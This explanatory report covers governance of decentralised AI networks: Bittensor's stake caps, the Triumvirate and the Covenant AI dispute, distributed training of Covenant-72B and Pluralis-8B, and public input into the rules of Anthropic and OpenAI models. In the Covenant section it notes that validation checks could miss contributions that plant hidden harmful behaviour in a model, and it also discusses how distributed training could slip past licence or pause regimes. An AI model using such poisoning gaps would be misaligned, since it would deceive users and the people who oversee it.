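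Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet in a subnet at the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. If that wallet had 100 tokens, one with 10,000 would count as having 100. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1 and 2 per cent to about 20 per cent, with similar results from daily, weekly and monthly records. They put the cost to large holders at 22 per cent. Gentler formulas, which shrink large stakes instead of capping them, made a majority only two or three times harder to assemble.

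A holder could get round the cap by splitting 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets, the same trick that defeats quadratic voting. Splitting would not be free, because registering on a subnet costs money. But Lui and Sun tested the cap on past records, from a time when nobody had a reason to split their tokens to avoid it.

They also tried three ways to tie pay to performance. The strongest, which pays miners partly or wholly according to trust, raised the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. A bonus of up to 20 per cent for trusted miners raised the correlation between performance and reward by only 0.009. Since trust measures agreement, paying miners more for it could also discourage unusual work that validators are slow to appreciate.

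Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have an interest in how a rival looks, but they used public data that others can check. The bigger limitation is that the data stop the day before Dynamic TAO began. Lui and Sun called for a study of its effects, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study since. According to Bittensor's July 2026 release notes, nearly half of all TAO was staked on the root network, but that figure doesn't show how many people owned it.

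### Two signatures out of three

Holders of stake would not control Bittensor's rules even if the stake were evenly spread. A master key called sudo can change anything in Bittensor's software, including Yuma consensus. Three people, known as the Triumvirate, hold it jointly, and any two of them can use it. Blockworks reports that they work for the Opentensor Foundation, which ran Bittensor from the start, and that the foundation has not published their names.

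Large stakeholders once had some influence through a senate, which approved the Triumvirate's proposals by majority vote, according to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024). The senators were the validators with the most stake behind them, so small holders could influence the senate only by delegating their stake. The senate could block changes but not propose them, and no change took effect until a member of the Triumvirate closed the vote. The developers have since removed the senate's code from the network, according to Bittensor's July 2026 guide, also titled *Governance*.

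Under its planned replacement, a group of up to 20 appointed proposers may submit a change, and the Triumvirate then has seven days to approve it by two votes to one. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported that the first draft, from February 2026, gave most of the proposers' places to accounts that the Opentensor Foundation controlled. Later versions describe the proposers as community members.

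Approved changes go to a second group of up to 32 reviewers. Half are the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices among those at least 180 days old. The other half are the largest stakeholders on the root network, measured by a running average so that nobody can buy a seat overnight. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), the software would reselect both halves every 60 days.

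The reviewers have between one and two days to vote. If 75 per cent vote yes, the change takes effect at once, and if 51 per cent vote no, it fails. If neither has happened by then, it takes effect anyway. With 32 reviewers, opponents would need 17 votes within two days, and anyone who didn't vote would in effect be voting yes. On Fetch.ai, by contrast, low turnout nearly blocked a merger that almost every voter supported. Bittensor's design prevents low turnout from blocking a change, but it leaves only a weak check on the Triumvirate, and there would be no check at all until the reviewers are in place.

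The system has not started. A preview version of the documentation, Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), described it as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but that page was last edited five days before that date. On 11 June, Taostats, a site that tracks the network's data, reported in *Governance* (2026) that the code was unfinished and had not reached even the first test network. Official pages in July and August still described the system as undeployed. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* shows that an upgrade was waiting for the Triumvirate's signatures in late August. On 5 December 2026, Bittensor's *Release process* still required two of the three signatures for every upgrade to the main network, and no vote by anyone else.

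That procedure has safeguards. An automated system first tests each upgrade on two trial networks, and anyone can rebuild the code and check that it matches what the Triumvirate is about to sign. The public can therefore inspect each upgrade before it takes effect. People who object can sell their TAO or leave, but they cannot block the upgrade. Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027.

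Bittensor's decisions firmly bind miners and validators, who receive whatever payment the software calculates. The Triumvirate's members are less constrained because they can replace the software. Between July and October 2026, they approved more than ten upgrades, several of which changed who gets paid and how much.

### Covenant AI walks out

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, making public the question of who really runs the network. Covenant was one of Bittensor's best-known builders and had used the network to train Covenant-72B, a large language model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise of decentralisation "a lie" and described its governance as theatre, according to the German news site BTC-ECHO. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell by about 18 per cent.

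Dare mainly accused Steeves of having much more control than the network's public image suggested. Covenant alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to its subnets, taken away its moderation rights and declared its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it. It also accused him of pressuring it by visibly selling tokens during the dispute.

BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of any of Covenant's accusations. It contrasted them with Bittensor's charter, which contains a promise to prevent centralised control, and reported that Steeves's side had responded by announcing a new model of subnet ownership. That announcement neither confirms nor refutes the accusations. Steeves's role is also hard to judge from his formal position. According to Blockworks, he stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026 and is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation. Yet in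 May he presented the network's plans, including one to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation.

Some of what Covenant described was certainly possible. Two members of the Triumvirate could have cut off a subnet's payments by changing the software, although outsiders do not know whether Steeves holds one of the keys. Without needing a key, anyone with a large holding of a subnet's token could have reduced its income by selling, because in April the software paid subnets according to how much TAO flowed in and out. Dynamic TAO, which had taken power over subnets away from 64 validators, had given every large investor this way to punish a subnet.

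Covenant could not appeal to a vote, so its only remedy was to leave. When it did, it gave up its income from the network, and the network lost the team behind its best-known model.

The main reform that followed, called conviction, lets people take over a subnet by locking up its tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported the plan in May, and it took effect in July. Once a subnet is more than a year old, its ownership can pass to whoever has shown the most commitment to it. If someone locks up *L* tokens indefinitely, their conviction after *t* days is

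L(1 − e^(−t/43)),

so 1,000 tokens count as about 630 after 43 days and 865 after 86 days. Under the original rule, ownership became open to challenge when the conviction of all lockers together exceeded 10 per cent of the subnet's tokens. An August upgrade made takeovers cheaper by changing which tokens count, and the next one corrected this by requiring a single challenger to reach 18 per cent alone. Somebody who locked up 20 per cent would need about 99 days.

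The current owner has an advantage because tokens locked in the owner's favour count in full immediately. An owner with enough tokens can respond at the last moment to a challenger approaching 18 per cent.

Conviction protects a subnet's investors against an owner who neglects it or walks away, as Covenant did. It does much less about Covenant's own complaint, because an owner whom the Triumvirate treats unfairly still has nobody to appeal to, and now also risks losing the subnet to a richer rival. The two-stage system would address the complaint. Steeves promised it for the summer of 2026, but it has not yet been introduced.

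A further change may make scoring less decentralised. *Releases* lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, under which miners' pay follows the scores of the validator with the most stake. In the first version of the example, Ada would decide alone with 40 per cent of the stake, and Xan would get 70 per cent of the pay. If Cleo had the 40 per cent instead, Yara would get 90 per cent of the pay, and Ada and Ben could not change this even though they held a majority of the stake between them. The option would let subnets have many more members, and each subnet could choose whether to use it. In October, CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* described it as already released, but the official list still shows it as upcoming.

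### No rule about harm

Bittensor has detailed rules against cheating. Miners may have to post a deposit that they lose access to if they misbehave, and validators who inflate scores lose income. These rules all protect people in the network from one another. In November 2026, the index of Bittensor's official documentation covered topics from wallets to quantum-resistant signatures but listed no page about AI safety or harmful use. Safety was a subject for debate at the Montreal conference.

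An individual subnet can do better if its owner chooses to. The owner could tell validators to give a score of zero to any model that helps with a cyberattack, which would give miners a financial reason to build models that refuse. But Yuma consensus would just as readily enforce a standard that favoured models without safeguards, if a subnet's owner and validators wanted one. People outside the network who might be harmed have no stake they could use to object.

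Steeves said when he presented his plans in May that proposers would eventually be able to vote to stop payments to subnets that were clearly abusing the system. His examples were owners who manipulate the payment formula, but members could presumably use the same power against a dangerous project. Under the two-stage system, a decision could take up to nine days. For now, two members of the Triumvirate could cut off a subnet's payments with a single upgrade. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, they could not switch off the models themselves, because miners run the models on their own machines and can keep running them without the payments as long as someone covers the electricity bill.

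## Training large models on many owners' computers

Covenant AI left Bittensor after a quarrel, but the model it had trained there, Covenant-72B, matters to anyone who hopes a decentralised network can steer AI. If only companies with giant data centres can train powerful models, networks depend on those companies to give models away.

Some companies release their models' weights for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found that in 2026 the best open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. A network can therefore host quite capable AI without training any. But the founder of Pluralis, which develops distributed training, objects that this depends on large companies continuing to release weights.

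### Why training normally needs one data centre

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through different text at the same time. After every step, they average their proposed adjustments, known as gradients, to keep their copies of the model identical.

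In a data centre, a training step can take less than a second, because the chips exchange hundreds of gigabits per second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put ordinary Internet connections at hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the usual way of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take 5,000 years over typical home connections.

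Unreliable machines are a further problem because no chip can start the next training step until every chip has finished the last one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can replace a broken chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model, but this hardly works with volunteers' machines, because some volunteers may leave every few minutes.

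### Sending less data, less often

In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model separately for many steps and then shares only the total change. Its inventors left up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The model Covenant-72B was trained with a later method, SparseLoCo, which also compresses the changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate how much data this saves.

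The model has 72 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, a full set of gradients takes up 288 gigabytes, and the usual method would send one after every step. Covenant's participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They then divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore took

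64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is about 146 times less. The table shows what one participant would upload during 30 steps of training over a connection of 110 megabits per second.

| Method | Data sent | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients after every step | 8,640 GB | 7.3 days |
| Full changes after 30 steps | 288 GB | 5.8 hours |
| Compressed changes after 30 steps | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes |

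Each participant keeps the values it leaves out and adds 95 per cent of each to the next round's changes, so a small correction that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send.

Each participant also has to download everyone else's changes. With 20 participants, that is about 37 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report upload and download limits of 110 and 500 megabits per second, but an average of only 70 seconds for the whole exchange. Their figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which would mean connections eight times as fast. The speed required matters to anyone hoping to take part from home. If the exchange takes 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, the chips are busy about 94 per cent of the time, but if it takes more than 12 minutes, that falls to about 62 per cent.

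Training separately also wastes some computation, because participants partly duplicate or undo one another's work. Epoch AI reports that increasing the number of DiLoCo participants from one to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a run in a data centre to reach the same quality.

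### How Covenant-72B was made

Earlier distributed runs accepted only participants the organisers had approved in advance. Covenant let anyone with the hardware join, and at least 70 identities on Bittensor's blockchain contributed to the run, although one owner may hold several. On average, 24 of them submitted changes in each round, and the software used about 17 of the submissions. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so Covenant was open more to small computing firms than to the general public.

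Because anyone could join, some participants might send junk to collect the rewards. A system called Gauntlet therefore tested a sample of the submissions in each round by applying each change to the model and measuring whether its prediction errors fell. It also checked that participants had done their own work. If a change reduced errors more on randomly chosen text than on the text the participant was supposed to use, the participant had probably copied someone else's change, so Gauntlet gave it a negative score. The software also scaled down unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate the average.

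These checks are good at catching useless work. They might not catch a change that improves the model's predictions while also teaching it hidden harmful behaviour, because Gauntlet mainly measures prediction error. The system also depended on one company, Cloudflare, whose storage participants used to exchange their changes.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 per cent for K2, models of similar size that were each trained in a single data centre. It did slightly worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Two earlier distributed models scored far lower on MMLU. INTELLECT-1, by the company Prime Intellect, scored 32.7 per cent, and an early version of Consilience, by Nous Research, scored 24.2 per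 cent, about what guessing would achieve.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods, so the scores do not isolate the effect of distributed training. The scores do show that strangers can train a competent model together over the Internet. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so by March 2026 the leading distributed project had roughly caught up with a company model that was almost three years old.

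### The distance to the frontier

Researchers compare training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which for Covenant-72B gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

The table applies the same estimate to other runs, except that the figure for Pluralis-8B is the one its developers measured.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Source of computers |
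|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis and volunteers |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable chips |

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record in a press release. The company says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with the telecoms operator China Mobile, and has begun retraining it in public. The parameter count alone is not enough to decide the dispute, because training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens would have taken only about a tenth of the computation used for INTELLECT-1.

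In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest distributed runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used a similar amount of computation to those distributed runs. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap may be several thousandfold by the end of 2026.

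The computation used in distributed training had been growing even faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years, but they would need a huge supply of computers. Epoch AI compared this with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what models of GPT-4's generation required. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Epoch AI thinks distributed projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

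Cost could also hold them back. Each unit of computing power used to train Pluralis-8B achieved 63 per cent as much training as it would have in an efficient data centre. Spare computers might be cheap enough to make up for that, but Allen and colleagues found that the industry has mostly tried to show that distributed training is possible and has not yet rigorously compared its costs with those of data centres. Prime Intellect trained a later model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

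Distributed networks may do better at improving existing models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts. Different computers can produce those attempts without exchanging much data, and they can use slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing open-weights model with 32 billion parameters. Building on existing models lets a network start close to the frontier, but only as long as companies keep releasing the weights of strong models.

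A project can also be open without pooling its participants' computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs during the run. Although the public can follow the work, the run depends on computing power from a single donor, the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens. This requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

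### Who made the decisions

Covenant's participants supplied machines and received tokens, while Covenant AI and its research partners decided what to build. They chose the training text and adjusted the learning settings during the run. They alone did the final training, which turned the model into a chatbot. Their examples for this stage covered chat, code, mathematics, science and agents' tasks, with no separate category for safety. They then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

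Pluralis wants "the collective" to own the models its participants train. Its largest run so far, Pluralis-8B, took place in May and June 2026. It was easier to join than Covenant's, since a powerful gaming computer with a fast connection was enough. Volunteers contributed 330 machines over 40 days. Yet Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis decided who could join and which part of the model they worked on. It also ran the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging.

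Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. An early snapshot of the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, shows the company providing 92 per cent. The volunteers' share grew later, but the parts that only Pluralis could run still had about 30 per cent of the total computing power, and the company also had four machines in every other part.

Contributors who dislike a decision can leave, but this gives them little influence when others are waiting to replace them. Machines at 612 Internet addresses tried to join Pluralis-8B, which had room for about 60 at a time, and only 208 got in. When many contributors left at once about two-thirds of the way through training, the model's errors rose briefly and then fell again without anyone intervening. Covenant's participants had slightly more effect, because the developers had to extend the training schedule when fewer turned up than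 expected. Supplying a machine to either project gave no one a say over what the model would learn or who could use it.

### Models that nobody holds in full

Once a project publishes its weights, as Covenant AI did, even a perfectly democratic group of contributors could not enforce rules about how others use the weights. Pluralis hopes to avoid this by dividing the model among its participants and never releasing it.

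Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages, each containing a few layers of the model. Several machines held copies of each stage, and each sample of text passed through one machine per stage. Splitting a model this way lets computers take part even if they are too small to hold all of it. Without compression, the data passed between stages would have been 671 megabits per sample, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis compressed it about a hundredfold. The method suits larger models better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computation within them.

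No volunteer held all of Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved copies of each stage, so it could have assembled the complete model. A volunteer could also try to collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against such collectors. Suppose the first stage of a tiny model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The two stages share a random number, say 8. The first multiplies its parameter by 8 and the second divides its own by 8, giving 48 and 0.625. The model still multiplies by 30, but a thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would get 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. Real stages use large grids of random numbers, repeat the change often and delete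 the numbers each time.

In tests on two models with up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output. Making one every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3 per cent. A thief could still repair mismatched stages by training them further, but this took at least 60 per cent as much text as training a new model from scratch. Needing that much training is a serious obstacle for a small group, but not for a frontier company, which could easily afford to train a model like Covenant-72B from scratch.

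The defence assumes that attackers control only a small share of the machines and that the system assigns stages at random. If a company controls admission, as Pluralis did, members have to trust it not to place its own machines in every stage.

If those conditions hold, a collective could enforce rules that would be unenforceable with open weights. It could charge for access and share the income, which is the main purpose of the design. It could refuse customers, limit what they ask for, or replace an unsafe version for everyone at once. Its members could also switch the model off. If the model ran in seven stages with 15 machines at each, the owners of the 15 machines at any one stage could halt it by withdrawing together, provided nobody else had a copy of their part. Goertzel's plan would use secret-sharing to split only an AI's control policy, whereas this method splits the model itself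 and avoids the most computationally demanding cryptography.

Like Goertzel's scheme, the method would not stop customers from training an imitation of the model on its answers. It would also prevent outside researchers from examining the full weights for hidden dangers, even if the code and training data were public. Whoever runs the machines controls the model, so nobody else could alter it if the operators misused it.

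### What this means for licences and pauses

Proposals to license or pause advanced AI often rely on computing power being concentrated in giant data centres, which Goertzel expects AGI not to need. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that some people worry about losing track of who can train frontier models if training becomes decentralised.

Suppose a law required a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B's run would be about 200 times too small to need one, and a run on a network the size of Folding@home about five times too small. A run on a network the size of Bitcoin's could exceed the limit thirtyfold, and inspectors who looked only for giant data centres might miss it. Lowering the limit would bring more distributed runs under the law but would not help inspectors find them. Epoch AI therefore expects distributed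 training to restrict which models such rules can reach.

A pause would be more vulnerable than a licence because it would hold the frontier still while distributed projects continued. If those projects kept growing 20-fold a year, as they have in the past, they would close a 1,000- to 5,000-fold gap in two to three years. The slowest schedule in Gan's model of racing labs is longer than that, at 69 months.

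However, growth on that scale would be hard to hide. Covenant's 20 places in each round required at least 160 B200 chips. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier data centre had about 300 times the network's computing power, so matching it would take nearly 50,000 of those chips. The Decentralization Research Center found that chip manufacturing remains concentrated, so governments could monitor or restrict sales even if the buyers were scattered. Gaming computers would be harder to control, but matching one frontier data centre would take millions of machines like those in Pluralis-8B.

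Large companies may spread their training across several sites before volunteers catch up. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that they could link smaller data centres near existing power plants, because no single site can easily supply enough electricity. Inspectors would have more sites to find, but each training run would still have one owner, whom a government could order to stop.

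## Letting the public write rules for a company's model

A company that owns a model can let outsiders help decide how the model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this. The approach is attractive because a frontier company that adopts the public's rules can apply them to its own systems, whereas Bittensor's members have no say over what a frontier model does.

Anthropic and OpenAI already write down how their models should behave, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model writes two answers to a request, an AI picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters, on which an older training method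 relies. Because the principles are ordinary sentences, people outside the company can write them.

### A constitution by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, to test letting the public write rules for a model. Huang, Liao and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

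A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not also match it by race. The organisers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because including such people in trials had caused problems with the data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything.

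Polis also looks for groups of like-minded people. Its software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and then searches for clusters. Here it found two. Each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723.

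Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group more protection than a simple majority vote would. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. If everyone in group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with a statement, it has 90 per cent support overall but scores only 0.70, so it fails. If 86 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes, despite having less support overall.

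But the formula protects only the groups the software finds. If the 14 per cent who reject the second statement all belong to one religious minority, spread evenly across both groups, the statement still becomes a rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the broader point that the process remains a kind of majority rule.

Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." To limit their own influence, staff changed the wording as little as possible and had two or three people do each step separately and then settle their differences.

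About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour to aim for rather than bad behaviour to avoid.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. To rate helpfulness and harmlessness, people talked to two models at once and chose the better reply. The ratings are relative to a commercial model, Claude Instant 1.2, whose score is set to 0.

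| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules therefore did not reduce the model's measured ability. The difference in harmlessness is barely statistically significant, and a gap of 22 points means the higher-scoring model wins about 53 per cent of comparisons. It is also unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

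The clearest improvement was in social bias. The test uses questions that the model lacks the information to answer, to see whether it relies on a stereotype. For example, the model might be told only that one man is old and another is young, then asked which one is forgetful. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with an especially large drop for disability. Some of this may reflect general caution, since the same model also declined more often to give political opinions. There was also only one model per constitution, so we can't tell how much scores would vary between two models trained on the same rules.

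The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

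Participants knew that their rules would train a chatbot, but nothing obliged Anthropic to use those rules in its products. In March 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It did not add the other public principles that its constitution lacked, even though the public had endorsed them by the same method.

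### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023, OpenAI opened a competition for democratic ways to set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten won grants of $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports several difficulties the teams had. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team working in the Philippines found that speech-recognition tools worked poorly in local languages, which made it harder to capture the views of the people it had reached.

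In every session, the Collective Dialogues team found a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that these people strongly opposed. The team also looked for proposals that opposing camps could agree on. Its work with American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

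OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the largest exercise, in which people judged examples instead of writing rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to every request, and explained the ranking.

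To compare these choices with its rules, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure shows agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. As OpenAI acknowledges, that model had already learned from human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where a rule was vague, the model could have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the rule.

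Next, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. An AI looked for wording that would increase agreement, and a researcher read people's answers and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the AI had missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

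OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives examples of each outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of large-scale political targeting. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

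The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica. It allowed the assistant to criticise pseudoscience and required it to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent as seriously as explicit ones. The last two points had come up in the exercise, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for including them.

OpenAI's refusal on political targeting shows why a company might be right to overrule the public. Participants judged single answers to single requests. A letter that persuades one voter looks harmless, but the same service used on millions of voters could distort an election. OpenAI gave this as its reason for weighing the results against wider risks. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any result it disliked, and in this case only OpenAI judged whether the argument was sound.

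### Turning preferences into criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that also used what the same participants had written. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. OpenAI published the full collection and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request.

They then checked the criteria on new answers to 140 of the requests, judged by 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, individual judges preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. The result was similar for new participants, so the criteria reflect more than the tastes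 of the people who wrote them.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some people wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither criterion, only a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. A company that trained a model on this list would not see that people had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

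### Voting with tokens on a model's behaviour

Inclusive.AI, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded, let people vote with the tools of a DAO. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 114 Americans who already used generative AI. They read GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and then had 48 hours to vote on how the model should improve.

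The experiment randomly assigned people to one of four voting systems. Some used quadratic voting, and others used weighted voting, in which each token counted equally. Within each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the people held 80 per cent of them. In an unequal group of 30, each of the six large holders would have 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. Together they would control 80 per cent of the weighted votes, but half of the quadratic votes if each person backed a single option.

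The table shows how the average participant divided their tokens. The rows add up to less than 100 per cent, perhaps because some people did not use all their tokens.

| Voting system | Keep the model as it is | Give more specific facts | Add a way for users to give feedback | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
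| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts came first under all four systems. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes, but these figures offer little support for that. Each group had at most 30 people, whose choices varied widely, so even the gap between 43 and 33 per cent could easily be due to chance. The averages also count every participant equally, so they do not show how much the large holders affected the final count.

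The evidence on perceived fairness is stronger. People with equal tokens rated the process clearly higher for political equality, and combining equal tokens with quadratic voting reduced worries about unexpected results the most. Yet average satisfaction was similar in all groups, between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, and was highest under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. People can evidently be satisfied with a system that gives a few people most of the tokens, so a company can't prove that its process is fair by showing that participants were satisfied with it.

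### Who is asked, and about what

All these exercises left out people whom AI affects. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. They assumed this would not bias their sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but an employer or a government office could still use AI on the large minority who had not. OpenAI's participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. In the Inclusive.AI experiment, 51 per cent were Democrats and 22 per cent Republicans.

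Choosing different people can change the answer. Sharma and colleagues also interviewed ten journalists, who thought that a good account of the debate should convey its emotion and drama, while members of the public cared more about clear facts and neutrality. Neither group is wrong, so Condorcet's theorem cannot be used to choose between them.

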